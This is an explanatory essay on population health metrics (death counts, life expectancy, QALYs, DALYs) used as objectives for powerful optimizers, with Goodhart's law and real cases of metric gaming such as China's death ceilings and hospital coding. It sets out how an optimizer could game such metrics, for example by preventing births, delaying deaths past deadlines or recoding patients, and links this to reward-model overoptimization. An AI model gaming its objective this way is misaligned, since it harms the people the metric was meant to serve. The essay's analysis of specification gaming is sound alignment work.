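# Population health metrics as objectives for powerful optimizers

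## Five health metrics and what it means to optimize one

A population health metric is a single number, such as life expectancy or the number of deaths in a year, computed from records about the health and deaths of a group of people. Governments use these metrics to compare regions and countries, to see whether a population is getting healthier, and to decide which treatments to fund. In *Measuring Population Health Outcomes*, Parrish (2010) quotes the statistician Michael Wolfson as saying that they matter because they shift the focus of health policy from what goes into a health system, such as money and staff, to the health that results.

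Anyone choosing between actions can also use a health metric as a goal. A ministry can promise to cut the death rate, and a computer program can search thousands of vaccination schedules for the one with the fewest deaths. The harder someone works to improve a metric, the more it matters exactly what it counts. A metric that leads a ministry to sensible policies might lead a far more capable agent to choose a catastrophic action.

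### The five metrics

A death count is the number of people in a population who die during some period, usually a year. Dividing it by the size of the population gives the crude death rate. Old people are far more likely to die than young people, so a town full of pensioners has a high crude rate even if its hospitals are good. Statisticians therefore usually calculate the rate the population would have if it had some standard mix of ages, which is called an age-adjusted or age-standardised rate.

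The number of deaths and the death rate can move in opposite directions for decades. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) estimates deaths and illness worldwide. Its paper *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) reports that yearly deaths rose by 35.2% between 1950 and 2023, to 60.1 million, while the age-standardised death rate fell by 66.6%. Deaths rose because the population grew and aged. Someone who knew only the count would wrongly conclude that life had become more dangerous.

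Life expectancy at birth is the average age at death of an imaginary group that lives its whole life under one year's death rates. It is not a forecast of how long real people will live. If death rates keep falling, they will live longer than the figure, according to OECD's *Life expectancy at birth*. Women's life expectancy worldwide was 76.3 years in 2019, 74.7 in 2021 and 76.3 again in 2023, according to estimates by the GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators. The drop does not mean that girls born in 2021 lost 1.6 years of life. The pandemic raised that year's death rates, and the calculation applied them to every year of an imaginary life.

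The other two metrics count ill health as well as death. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of a woman who would live three more years at a quality weight of 0.61 without a new treatment, or five years at 0.97 with it. The treatment raises her total from 1.83 QALYs to 4.85, a gain of 3.02.

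A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to early death or ill health. The World Health Organization adds up both kinds of loss in *Disease burden, 2000–2021* to track the toll of each disease. The DALY is a gap measure, meaning it counts the shortfall from an ideal rather than the health people have. Fewer DALYs are therefore better, whereas with QALYs more is better.

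### One budget, three programmes

Suppose a health authority can afford only one of three equally priced programmes. Programme A saves 10 newborns, who each gain 80 years at a quality of life of 0.9. Programme B saves 40 people aged 85, who each gain 5 years at 0.6. Programme C treats 1,000 people with a chronic illness, raising their quality of life from 0.7 to 0.9 for 10 years, but saves no lives. In the table, a life-year is one year lived by one person.

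| Programme | Deaths averted | Life-years gained | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 newborns | 10 | 10 × 80 = 800 | 800 × 0.9 = 720 |
| B: 40 people aged 85 | 40 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 200 × 0.6 = 120 |
| C: 1,000 chronically ill people | 0 | 0 | 1,000 × 10 × 0.2 = 2,000 |

B ranks first on deaths averted, A on life-years and C on QALYs, by wide margins. C produces almost seventeen times as many QALYs as B but scores zero on the other two metrics.

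Each remaining metric follows one of these columns. The crude death rate for the year follows the death count, since the population is almost the same size under every programme. Life expectancy follows life-years. In a steady population with 10,000 births a year, programme A adds 800 ÷ 10,000 = 0.08 years to life expectancy, about a month, and programme B adds 0.02 years, about a week. DALYs averted equal QALYs gained if one sets each loss of health at one minus the quality weight and counts only the years people would really have lived. In practice neither assumption holds exactly. *Measuring the Benefits of Healthcare*, a case study of two preventive programmes, found that switching between QALYs and DALYs could change the conclusion of an economic evaluation, though the choice added no more uncertainty than other routine choices in such studies.

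All the columns are correct, but they measure different things, and people disagree about which matters. Parrish observes that societies differ in how they value a long life against well-being during it. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists unsettled or conflicting goals among the main causes of bad metrics. If the members of a committee want incompatible things, there may be no number that tracks every member's satisfaction.

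Planners faced this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic* reviewed 94 modelling studies of who should get vaccines first. The goal was to minimize deaths in 80 of them, cases or infections in 56, hospitalizations in 22 and years of life lost in 10, while 6 used QALYs or DALYs. The choice of metric affected which groups should go first. In the simulations of *Optimal vaccine allocation for COVID-19 in the Netherlands*, the schedule with the fewest infections did poorly on deaths, and vice versa, because young people do most of the spreading but are at little risk of dying.

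However, choosing the "wrong" metric sometimes did little harm. *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy* found no allocation that was best for deaths, years of life lost, cases and infections all at once. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's plan was best on none of the four, but the alternatives improved on it by only 0.19% for deaths, just under 1% for years of life lost and about 4% for cases and infections. Saving lives and saving life-years need not conflict either. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, a simulation of rules for allocating scarce ventilators, the rules that saved more lives on average also saved more life-years.

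The metrics seem to disagree more when the options differ more. They disagree widely about programmes A, B and C, which help entirely different people in different ways, and less about the ventilator rules, which all give the same kind of machine to the same kind of patient.

### From describing to optimizing

An objective is the quantity an agent tries to make as large or as small as it can. An optimizer is any agent or process that searches for the actions that score best on an objective, and a powerful one searches widely and can carry out what it finds. The simplest mathematical form of this, from which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, begin their survey of how agents make decisions, is

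$$\arg\max_{a \in \text{Actions}} f(a)$$

The formula computes a score *f(a)* for each available action *a* and returns the action with the highest score. If the actions are A, B and C and the score is deaths averted, it returns B. The choice depends only on the score, so it would still return B if B left all forty patients in constant pain.

Most objectives that anyone can write down are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of what people want. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives the step count as an everyday proxy for health. Hospital targets are also proxies. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's six-hour limit for emergency department stays, says the aim was to prevent needlessly long waits, not to give everyone a six-hour wait.

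A proxy can work well for description. A statistician computing last year's death rate did not choose the year for its rate, so nothing has pushed the number away from the health it stands for. Small choices based on a proxy are mostly safe too. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if, close to the present state of the world, raising it also raises what people care about. A sensibly built metric can often meet this condition. Real targets have sometimes worked this way. According to *Beyond Targets*, the studies that exposed the perverse effects of hospital targets also found genuine improvements.

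A longer list of options can expose a flaw in the death count. Suppose the authority with three programmes adds a fourth, D, which pays the registry office to stop recording deaths. A steady population with 10,000 births a year also has 10,000 deaths a year, so D would count as averting 10,000 deaths, against 40 for B. The metric is the same as before and the arithmetic is correct. The death count looked better than it was when the list held only medical programmes, because somebody had already removed every absurd option. An optimizer that draws up its own list doesn't have those options removed for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, compares the result to the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

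### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people or machines aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social statistics. According to Manheim, Goodhart was concerned with how inferences about a system break down when the rules change, while Campbell was concerned with how people exploit the numbers used to judge them.

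Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a metric and a goal can come apart.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise and affects every inexact metric. Such a metric can be written as *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the goal. A very high *M* usually reflects both a high *G* and lucky noise, so the top scorer is usually not as good as its score suggests. The hospital with the lowest death rate in the country this year is probably good but probably also lucky, and its rate next year will tend to be worse.

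Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to conditions where the usual relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Among people with high blood pressure, a lower reading means fewer strokes, but a patient with a reading of zero is dead.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a metric is correlated with a goal, but someone changes the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, healthy people seldom see a doctor, but a ministry that closed clinics to reduce visits would not make anyone healthier. Real cases are less obvious. *Care that Matters* (Saver, Martin and colleagues, 2015) found limited evidence that many measures of health-care quality in the United States lead to better health; the measures often reward intermediate results, such as control of a risk factor. In the crudest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the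 number to the desired value, as in Programme D.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* found that hospitals gamed the government's target in the three years after its introduction and got better at it over time.

This last problem can arise even with a single optimizer. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any sufficiently rich space of plans contains some that amount to adversaries, such as a plan that hands the work to a second agent with different aims. They also expect the four variants to appear roughly in order as optimization gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If they are right, how well a metric works under a weak optimizer is poor evidence of how well it will work under a strong one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early experiment on language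 models, left out adversarial effects because the models of the time were too weak to produce them, and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger models.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category in the fourfold division covers too much and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, classifies the failures differently. The complaint about the regressional variant is partly right for health metrics, because modest noise makes a choice disappointing but not harmful. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, the highest scores go with worse outcomes.

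### Three routes to a better number

Goodhart's variants explain why a proxy fails. With a health metric, we can also ask what the optimizer changed. Hunter's *Distorting the System, Distorting the Data or Improving the System* reports the management writer Brian Joiner's view that there are three ways to get better figures: improve the system, distort the system, or distort the data. Population health metrics allow a more specific list, because each is calculated from records about a group of people. The number can improve because people have become healthier, the records have changed, or different people are in the group. Gaming means improving a reported number by changing the records or the group's membership instead of making people healthier.

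One measure that *When Metrics Replace Values* (Chhabra, 2026) uses to show Goodhart's law at work in hospitals is the share of emergency patients who leave before a clinician has seen them. A hospital could reduce this share to zero by hiring enough doctors. It could also station a clinician at the entrance to greet each arrival and tick the box marked "seen", or turn people away whenever the waiting room was full, so that those who would have given up never became its patients. All three approaches give a score of zero, so an objective that consists only of the score ranks them equally.

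Health records can change without fraud, even when people's health does not. Using better data and a new statistical model, the GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators estimated death rates for 1950 to 2021 among children aged 5 to 14 in sub-Saharan Africa that were on average 87.3% higher than those in the study's previous edition.

Some records are easier to change than others. Parrish rates US death counts as highly valid because virtually all deaths are registered, but is less sure of the recorded causes of death. Self-reported health is even less reliable because it comes from surveys. In one large telephone survey that US states ran in 2008, the median state got answers from 34% of the people it tried to reach.

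Changes in who belongs to the population can also alter health statistics without anyone intending it. When a district builds a retirement village, its crude death rate rises and the rates in the places the residents came from fall, though no one's health has changed. Births and migration in general have this effect all the time.

Hunter remarks that real improvement is often much harder than either kind of distortion, which is why people are tempted to distort. A very capable agent could cure diseases that defeat present-day medicine, but it would also be better at altering records and at changing who is in the population. It would do whichever of these scored best, and that depends on how the metric is built.

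### Asking for the best-scoring action

We can test a metric by imagining an agent that can do almost anything and whose only goal is the best possible score. We write the metric out exactly, find every quantity in it that the agent could change, push each one as far as it will go, and look at the resulting world. If people live long and healthy lives in the best-scoring world, the metric has passed a hard test. If the best score comes from burning down the registry that supplies the data, then the metric had led to sensible decisions only because of something outside it, perhaps the law, conscience, or people's inability to do anything worse.

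This thought experiment tests the objective and does not predict what any present AI system will do. Neth acknowledges that it is controversial whether AI systems can be modeled as maximizers of a single quantity, and real systems work under instructions and limits that the thought experiment deliberately removes. Removing them helps show where the objective fails first, just as engineers test a model bridge to breaking point to find its weakest part.

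A metric's failure in the test also matters more for some users than for others. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power someone directs at the proxy. An authority that has to choose between programmes A, B and C will do some good whichever metric it adopts, because all three are decent uses of the money. An agent that draws up its own options may rank first an action that no health authority would have considered.

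## Counting deaths and lives saved

The death count is the simplest metric to test this way. Two related metrics appear in the news more often. Excess deaths are the deaths during an event, such as a pandemic, beyond the number expected without it. Deaths averted, which charities and governments usually call lives saved, are the deaths a programme prevented.

$$\text{excess deaths} = D_{\text{observed}} - D_{\text{expected}}$$

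$$\text{deaths averted} = D_{\text{without the programme}} - D_{\text{observed}}$$

A registry can supply the observed deaths. The other term in either formula has to be estimated, because it is the number of deaths that would have occurred under different conditions. Suppose a town has 1,000, 1,040 and 1,080 deaths in three successive years and then 1,300 in an epidemic year. If the expected number is the average of the earlier years, the epidemic killed 260 people. If it is 1,120, which continues the upward trend, the epidemic killed 180. If a model predicts 1,700 deaths without the town's vaccination campaign, the campaign averted 400 deaths. A model that assumed a more contagious virus would give a higher figure.

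Sometimes there is no reliable count even of the deaths that occurred. When China abruptly ended its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, the government was no longer reporting reliable death data. Researchers had to estimate the toll from death notices for members of the country's elite, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China's Zero-COVID Exit*.

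### Everyone dies once

Each person dies exactly once, so the total number of future deaths equals the number of people alive now plus the number born later, unless somebody never dies. A cure for cancer changes when people die and what they die of, but not the total number of deaths.

Ending ageing would not lower the total number of deaths. If people's only risk of death were a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, they would live for about 1,000 years on average. But the chance of surviving *n* years would be 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so everyone would still die eventually. To reduce the total, an agent would have to abolish death completely or prevent births. Preventing births is far easier, and each birth prevented removes exactly one death, but that is not what health ministries mean when they promise to reduce deaths.

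One possible fix is to discount the future, so that a later death counts for less. Discounting is routine in cost-benefit analysis. In the speech *Valuing Health*, John Graham (2003), who was then in charge of reviewing US federal regulations, calculated that 1,000 lives saved 50 years from now count as 608 at a discount rate of 1% a year, 228 at 3% and 34 at 7%.

The table scores four actions in a steady population of 800,000, where 10,000 people are born each year and everyone lives to exactly 80.

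| Action | Deaths in the next 10 years | Deaths over all time | Deaths over all time, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100,000 | no limit | 333,000 |
| Prevent all births | 100,000 | 800,000 | 302,000 |
| Kill everyone now | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Put off the deaths due in year 10 until the year is over | 90,000 | no limit | just under 333,000 |

When deaths are counted over all time, preventing births and killing everyone tie for the best score. Both end with 800,000 deaths and an empty country, even though people live decades longer if only births are prevented. Discounting improves the ranking by making killing everyone by far the worst option. However, preventing births still beats changing nothing, because each newborn adds a death, however heavily discounted, and the score doesn't include the 80 years of life before it.

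### Deaths just after the deadline

Real targets cover a limited period. Over ten years, preventing births doesn't reduce the number of deaths in this example, because nobody born in the period dies in it. In a real population, it would avoid only the deaths of babies and young children. Keeping people alive until the period ends does reduce the number.

Suppose an agent is scored on the number of deaths over ten years, with 10,000 deaths expected each year. If it delays every death by one year, the count falls from 100,000 to 90,000, and 100,000 people each gain a year of life. If it instead delays only the deaths due in year 10, and only until the first day of year 11, the count also falls to 90,000, but just 10,000 people gain an average of about six months. The second plan produces a twentieth as much extra life for the same score, and is presumably much cheaper.

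The agent would also stop paying for anything that prevents deaths only after the deadline, such as efforts to persuade teenagers not to smoke. A transplant unit rated on one-year survival has a similar reason to concentrate on the first twelve months. Starting a new count every year helps only if the same agent is also judged on next year's count, because an official who expects a promotion in December may not care what happens in January.

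### China's death ceilings

China has run something close to an experiment on this. In January 2004 its State Council, the highest administrative authority, called for national and local targets for accidental deaths. The work safety regulator then gave each province yearly "death ceilings", one for all accidental deaths and others for categories such as coal mining, railways, roads and fires. The first-year goal was to cut accidental deaths nationally by 2.5%. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily* printed the figures along with the ceilings.

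Officials who exceeded a ceiling could be denied promotion. The economist Raymond Fisman, in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), gave the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300 workplace deaths. Its leader was safe at 1,300 deaths but probably would not be promoted at 1,301. Some provinces put the same pressure on local officials by adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules. Guangdong was the first, in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provinces had such rules by June 2015.

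Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, find that reported deaths across all categories fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, or nearly 8% a year. For every category and year, they divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling. If officials had only been making work safer, there should have been about as many ratios just above 1 as just below it. Instead, the distribution dropped sharply at 1 in all eight categories, with many provinces ending the year slightly under the ceiling and very few slightly over.

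After three quarters of the year, the only such break was a smaller one in coal mining. So the results just above the ceiling disappeared in the last few months, when officials could see how close they were to it.

Deaths are harder to fake than most statistics because there is a body, but someone still has to classify them. A road death counted towards the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days of the accident. Later deaths were recorded as natural. Fisman and Wang cite a 2007 report in the newspaper *Southern Weekly* that described the incentive this created to keep badly injured people alive for at least a week, especially when a province was close to its limit at the end of the year. This is an example of the deadline trick in the table. Fisman told the American Economic Association that he and Wang were claiming only that officials found some way to fudge the numbers, not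 that deaths went unreported. He compared it to stories about Chicago police reclassifying some homicides as natural deaths when they were under pressure to reduce homicides.

It is less clear why officials who could adjust the figures didn't report far fewer deaths than the ceiling allowed. Very low numbers might have attracted an audit. Ceilings also closely followed the previous year's deaths, so reporting very few deaths one year would have made the next year's ceiling harder to meet. But Fisman and Wang found no sign that anyone inflated death counts to get a higher ceiling.

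The programme may still have saved lives, and Fisman and Wang say they cannot rule out real safety gains. A province might have made its mines and roads much safer and then falsified its count by only a few deaths to stay under the ceiling. Provinces were about half as likely to exceed a ceiling once they had "no safety, no promotion" rules, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. The rules may also have worked partly by giving officials at different levels a shared interest in the same false report.

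*Where Are the Missing Dead?* (Liu 2023) adds some evidence of misreporting. Using records of individual accidents from 2000 to 2005, Liu found that the ceilings reduced reported deaths by 33.8%, and that the fall came entirely from sectors where officials could not monitor their peers. Road deaths did not clearly fall. Safer working practices should not depend on whether officials can check each other's reports, so the fall looks more like concealment than improved safety. However, roads may be harder to make safer than factories within two years.

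The provincial officials were fairly weak optimizers working on one of the most objective numbers in public life, yet they still found ways to exploit how it was defined. A ceiling on deaths from all causes would have made reclassification useless, but it would not have addressed postponed or unregistered deaths.

### Lives against life-years

If averting a death only postpones it, the length of the delay matters. A death count leaves this out and so ignores age, which is why programme B's 85-year-olds ranked above programme A's newborns.

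In the United States this became a political fight over a proposal called Clear Skies, which would have cut pollution from power plants. US agencies convert deaths averted into money using the "value of a statistical life", the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer death. One Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analysis used $6.1 million for every life, and another used $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for people over 70, according to the Federalist Society. The lower value mattered a great deal because people over 65 made up 76% of the deaths that the proposal was expected to prevent, according to *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024).

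Critics called it the "senior death discount". Some demonstrators wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off" at a protest covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. By early May 2003, EPA head Christie Whitman had given in. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) quotes her as saying, "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making." Later that month Graham, whose office had asked for the discount, told agencies to drop it and use the same value at all ages, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*.

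Graham had earlier made a moral argument for counting life-years, using an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. People behind a "veil of ignorance", who did not know their own age, health or wealth, might rationally choose whichever policies produced the most healthy years of life. Someone who could turn out to be either 5 or 85 would have more to lose at 5. According to a related "fair innings" argument, old people have already had the years that a young person would lose.

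On the other side, the older people's organisation AARP (2003) called the discount discriminatory and unscientific. It objected that a single cut-off at 70 was arbitrary, and asked why regulators adjusted for age but not for sex, which also predicts how long people will live. It also said that the author of the research behind the discount had called it "woefully out-of-date". These are good objections to the 37% figure. But the complaint about the cut-off is a reason to count remaining years properly at every age, as AARP more or less says in its letter.

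Kniesner and Viscusi raise a different objection, that people's own choices do not fit the life-years view. Economists can infer how much workers value their safety from the extra pay they accept for dangerous jobs. Estimated this way, the value of a statistical life is $6.1 million at age 18, rises to $14.3 million at 46 and falls only to $9.4 million at 62. If remaining years were all that mattered, it would be highest at 18. Kniesner and Viscusi would use the same value per life at all ages in most cases, and a value per life-year for treatments that extend life only briefly.

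Evidence about what people will pay for safety is a weaker guide to what a health metric should count than it looks, because what they will pay depends on how much money they have. Graham suggested that this might explain why people of 40 and 60 valued safety equally in some studies, although the 40-year-olds stood to lose twice as many years. He also suggested that older people might value their few remaining years more highly, which would be a much better reason to treat the ages alike.

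The dispute continues. The European Commission moved to a value per life-year, according to Resources for the Future's *Mortality Risk Valuation and Age*. In the United States, an age discount returned in steeper form, with little controversy, in the EPA's 2023 estimates of the harm from greenhouse gases. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that the EPA's method implies a value of $24.8 million at birth, $12.6 million at 40 and $2.8 million at 80. They also estimate that adjusting for years of life lost would more than double the cost per life saved of environmental regulations, because these mostly help older people. Rules about car crashes would remain about as cost-effective as before.

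For a human regulator, the choice between counting deaths averted and counting life-years mainly affects priorities, but a powerful optimizer has more reason to exploit the metric. An agent that earns a full point for every death averted before a deadline will look for people it can easily keep alive until then. If it is instead scored on life-years, including those after the deadline, giving a dying patient a few extra days adds almost nothing to its score.

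### Totals of lives saved

Global health organisations often publish a running total of deaths averted. In September 2026, the Global Fund, which finances programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, put the number of lives its partnership has helped save since 2002 at 72 million (Global Fund, 2026).

*Methodological and Policy Limitations of Quantifying the Saving of Lives* (McCoy, Jensen and colleagues, 2013) examined an earlier total of 8.7 million lives saved by mid-2012. The Fund had counted tuberculosis treatments, mosquito nets and people on HIV drugs, then estimated how many deaths each had prevented. For instance, it counted every tuberculosis treatment as 0.33 lives saved.

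Their most damaging criticism was that the model compared treatment with no treatment, although tuberculosis treatment was already well established when the Fund began. Using 1995 death rates as the baseline would have cut the estimate of lives saved from tuberculosis by several million, to between a quarter and a third of the original figure. McCoy and colleagues also objected to how the Fund shared out credit. Programmes it supported accounted for 45% of people on HIV treatment worldwide, while the Fund supplied about 10% of the money for HIV programmes. The US government's AIDS programme, PEPFAR, claimed 1.5 million of the same patients. Since the Fund paid for performance, the people who reported the numbers also had a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

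Three of the Fund's staff, Low-Beer, Komatsu and Kunii (2013), replied in the same journal with *Saving Lives in Health*. They argued that the estimate was conservative because it left out HIV prevention, malaria deaths among adults and the effect of treatment on the spread of tuberculosis. Independent agents checked the national data systems every six months. The staff also said that the Fund had only meant to show what the programmes it supported had achieved, and had never meant to claim the lives for itself. They agreed that the method did not measure mortality directly, since many of the countries had poor death registration.

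The reply is reasonable if the total describes national health programmes, but it doesn't answer the criticism for a donor who wants to know what another dollar would achieve or what would have happened without the Fund. In *Mortality changes after grants from the Global Fund*, Yan, Korenromp and Bendavid (2015) wrote that the Fund's effect on health was still unknown, because existing evaluations either measured intermediate outcomes or ignored what would have happened anyway. Korenromp had worked on the Fund's original method and was one of its critics in 2013.

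The Fund has since changed its calculation. It relies on estimates from the World Health Organization and UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, rather than producing its own, which makes it harder for the Fund to overstate its results. But since 2017 it has counted every life saved by the national programmes in each country where it invests, whatever its share of the cost. Its *Results Methodology* defends this with the example of an HIV programme in which one funder buys the drugs, another runs the clinics and the government handles the supply chain. All three are essential, so any division of the credit would be arbitrary.

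The point about joint work is fair, but counting lives this way would make the total a terrible objective. An agent that maximized it could give a token grant to every country not yet on the list and count all the lives those countries' own programmes were already saving.

The tuberculosis formula has a worse problem, which is that preventing cases lowers the score. It calculates lives saved by multiplying the number of cases by the share of patients who would die without treatment, then subtracting actual deaths. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 40% would die without treatment, and 5% die with it. The formula gives 400 − 50 = 350 lives saved. If better prevention halves the number of cases, actual deaths fall from 50 to 25, but the formula gives only 200 − 25 = 175 lives saved. The Global Fund acknowledges that the method leaves out the effect of treatment on the number of cases, and describes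 the result as conservative. But because of this omission, an optimizer would raise its score with every new infection it could treat, and eradicating tuberculosis would reduce the lives saved each year to zero.

The malaria formula avoids this by comparing actual deaths with the number expected at the 2000 death rate, so preventing infections does count. But it applies the 2000 rate to everyone who now lives in a malaria area. As long as the current death rate is below the 2000 rate, an agent could increase the formula's count of lives saved by moving people into areas where they can catch malaria.

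## Death rates and survival rates

A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of people who could have died. The survival rate is the share who did not die, so if 4% of patients die within a year of an operation, the one-year survival rate is 96%. Dividing allows comparison between groups of different sizes, but it also makes the rate depend on the denominator. A death rate falls if fewer people die or if more people join the group without dying.

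### What the denominator does

In a population whose size and age structure stay constant, the crude death rate equals one divided by life expectancy. In the earlier example of a steady country of 800,000 people where everyone lives to exactly 80, the 10,000 deaths a year make 12.5 deaths per 1,000 people, or 1/80. If everyone lived to 100 instead, there would eventually be a million people and still 10,000 deaths a year. The rate would fall to 10 per 1,000 only because the population was larger.

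This link does not hold in a growing population. Suppose that in a second country everyone lives to exactly 70, and births have risen by 2% a year for generations, to 10,000 this year. The people dying this year were born 70 years ago, when there were only about 2,500 births. The population is about 382,000, so the crude death rate is 6.5 per 1,000. That is about half the first country's rate, even though people in the second country die ten years younger.

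The crude rate can also mislead about a single country over time. In this example, the population stays at one million but grows older.

| | People, year 1 | Deaths per 1,000, year 1 | People, year 21 | Deaths per 1,000, year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 900,000 | 3 | 750,000 | 2 |
| 65 and over | 100,000 | 60 | 250,000 | 40 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 8.7 | 1,000,000 | 11.5 |

The death rate fell by a third in both age groups, but the crude death rate rose by about a third because far more people were at an age when death is common.

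Age-standardisation removes this effect. As a formula,

$$\text{standardised rate} = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

Here *m*ᵢ is the death rate in age group *i* and *w*ᵢ is that group's share of the standard population. With year 1's age distribution as the standard, the rate falls from 8.7 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8. It would also fall by a third with any other weights, because the death rate fell by a third in both groups.

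The choice of weights matters when one group does better and another does worse. Suppose a neighbouring country has 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 46 per 1,000 among older people, compared with 2 and 40 in the first country's year 21. If 10% of the standard population is 65 or over, the neighbour looks healthier, with a standardized rate of 5.5 deaths per 1,000 against 5.8. If the share is 25%, it looks less healthy, at 12.25 against 11.5. The ranking flips when the share passes one in seven. A statistician cannot determine from the death records which share to use.

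If an agent pursues the standardized rate as an objective, the weights determine how it trades off deaths between age groups. With the 10% standard, cutting the rate among under-65s by 1 per 1,000 improves the score as much as cutting the rate among older people by 9 per 1,000. In the year-21 population, the first change prevents 750 deaths and the second prevents 2,250. The agent would therefore treat one death under 65 as equal to three among older people, although whoever picked the standard population may only have wanted to make the figures comparable.

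### Rating surgeons and hospitals

A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths than others even if its doctors are excellent. Statisticians correct for this by estimating each patient's chance of dying from age, diagnosis and other recorded conditions. Adding up these chances gives the hospital's expected number of deaths.

$$\text{risk-adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}} \times \text{average death rate}$$

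A hospital can lower its ratio of actual to expected deaths by saving patients. It can also make its patients look sicker on paper, which raises the expected deaths, or turn away patients whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose a heart surgeon operates on 95 patients with a 2% risk of death and five with a 30% risk, but the model puts those five at 15%. On average 3.4 patients will die, against 2.65 expected, so the surgeon looks 28% worse than average. If the surgeon turns the five away, the surgeon looks average. Those five may well die of heart disease instead, but their deaths will not be counted in any surgeon's figures.

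New York State began publishing risk-adjusted death rates for coronary bypass operations in the early 1990s, first for hospitals and then for individual surgeons. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the risk-adjusted rate fell 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The unadjusted rate fell only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The adjusted rate fell more because patients were recorded as sicker than before. Some probably were sicker, but hospitals had also started recording risk factors more thoroughly, and the reported share of patients with chronic lung disease more than doubled in the programme's first two years.

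In a 1999 survey of New York's heart surgeons by Burack and colleagues, 62% of those who replied said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting.

It is harder to establish whether patients as a whole benefited. Peterson and colleagues (1998) studied elderly patients and found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. New Yorkers did not travel to other states for surgery more often, and elderly heart-attack patients became more likely to get a bypass. These results suggest real improvement without much loss of access. But Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked at all elderly heart-attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, in New York, Pennsylvania and states without report cards. They found that report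 cards led surgeons to operate on healthier patients and left sicker patients worse off. Their study is a better test of the overall effect because it includes patients whom surgeons refuse.

England's version of the risk-adjusted rate is the hospital standardised mortality ratio, which is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, times 100. It adjusts for palliative care (care for comfort rather than cure), since many patients receiving it will die whatever the hospital does. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 expected deaths and 60 actual deaths. Its ratio is 120, which is worse than average. If the hospital then codes 40 of these patients as palliative, and this raises each one's estimated risk of death from 5% to 50%, expected deaths rise to 68. The ratio falls to 88, which is better than average, even though the hospital has not treated anyone differently.

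Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019) report in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity* that the share of British hospital deaths with a palliative code rose drastically between 2006 and 2013, and they treat this as a sign of gaming. Some of the increase may have been overdue, since hospitals were also expanding palliative care and had often failed to record it. Once every hospital uses the code freely, it will predict death less strongly when statisticians refit the model, and the advantage of using it will shrink. A hospital that codes sparingly will then look worse than it is. A newer English indicator avoids the problem by making no allowance for palliative care, but it penalises hospitals that look after many dying people.

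Qiu and colleagues also looked for a different kind of gaming. Many ratings count deaths within 30 days of surgery, so a hospital could improve its rating by keeping hopeless cases on life support until day 31. They examined 1.7 million surgical admissions to 158 US hospitals in 2010 and 2011 and compared deaths on days 26 to 30 with deaths on days 31 to 35. No hospital had a statistically significant rise in deaths after day 30, but the test probably could not have detected one. Because they tested so many hospitals, they required a p-value of 0.00029 or less. If they compared five daily death rates with another five, as their description suggests, the test could not give a p-value below about 0.004, however many deaths were delayed. The survival curve for all the hospitals combined is better evidence, and it has no visible drop after day 30. An earlier study of bypass patients in Massachusetts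 and New York also found no rise. Delaying deaths past day 30 therefore does not seem to have been common, though a few hospitals could have done it without visibly changing the combined curve.

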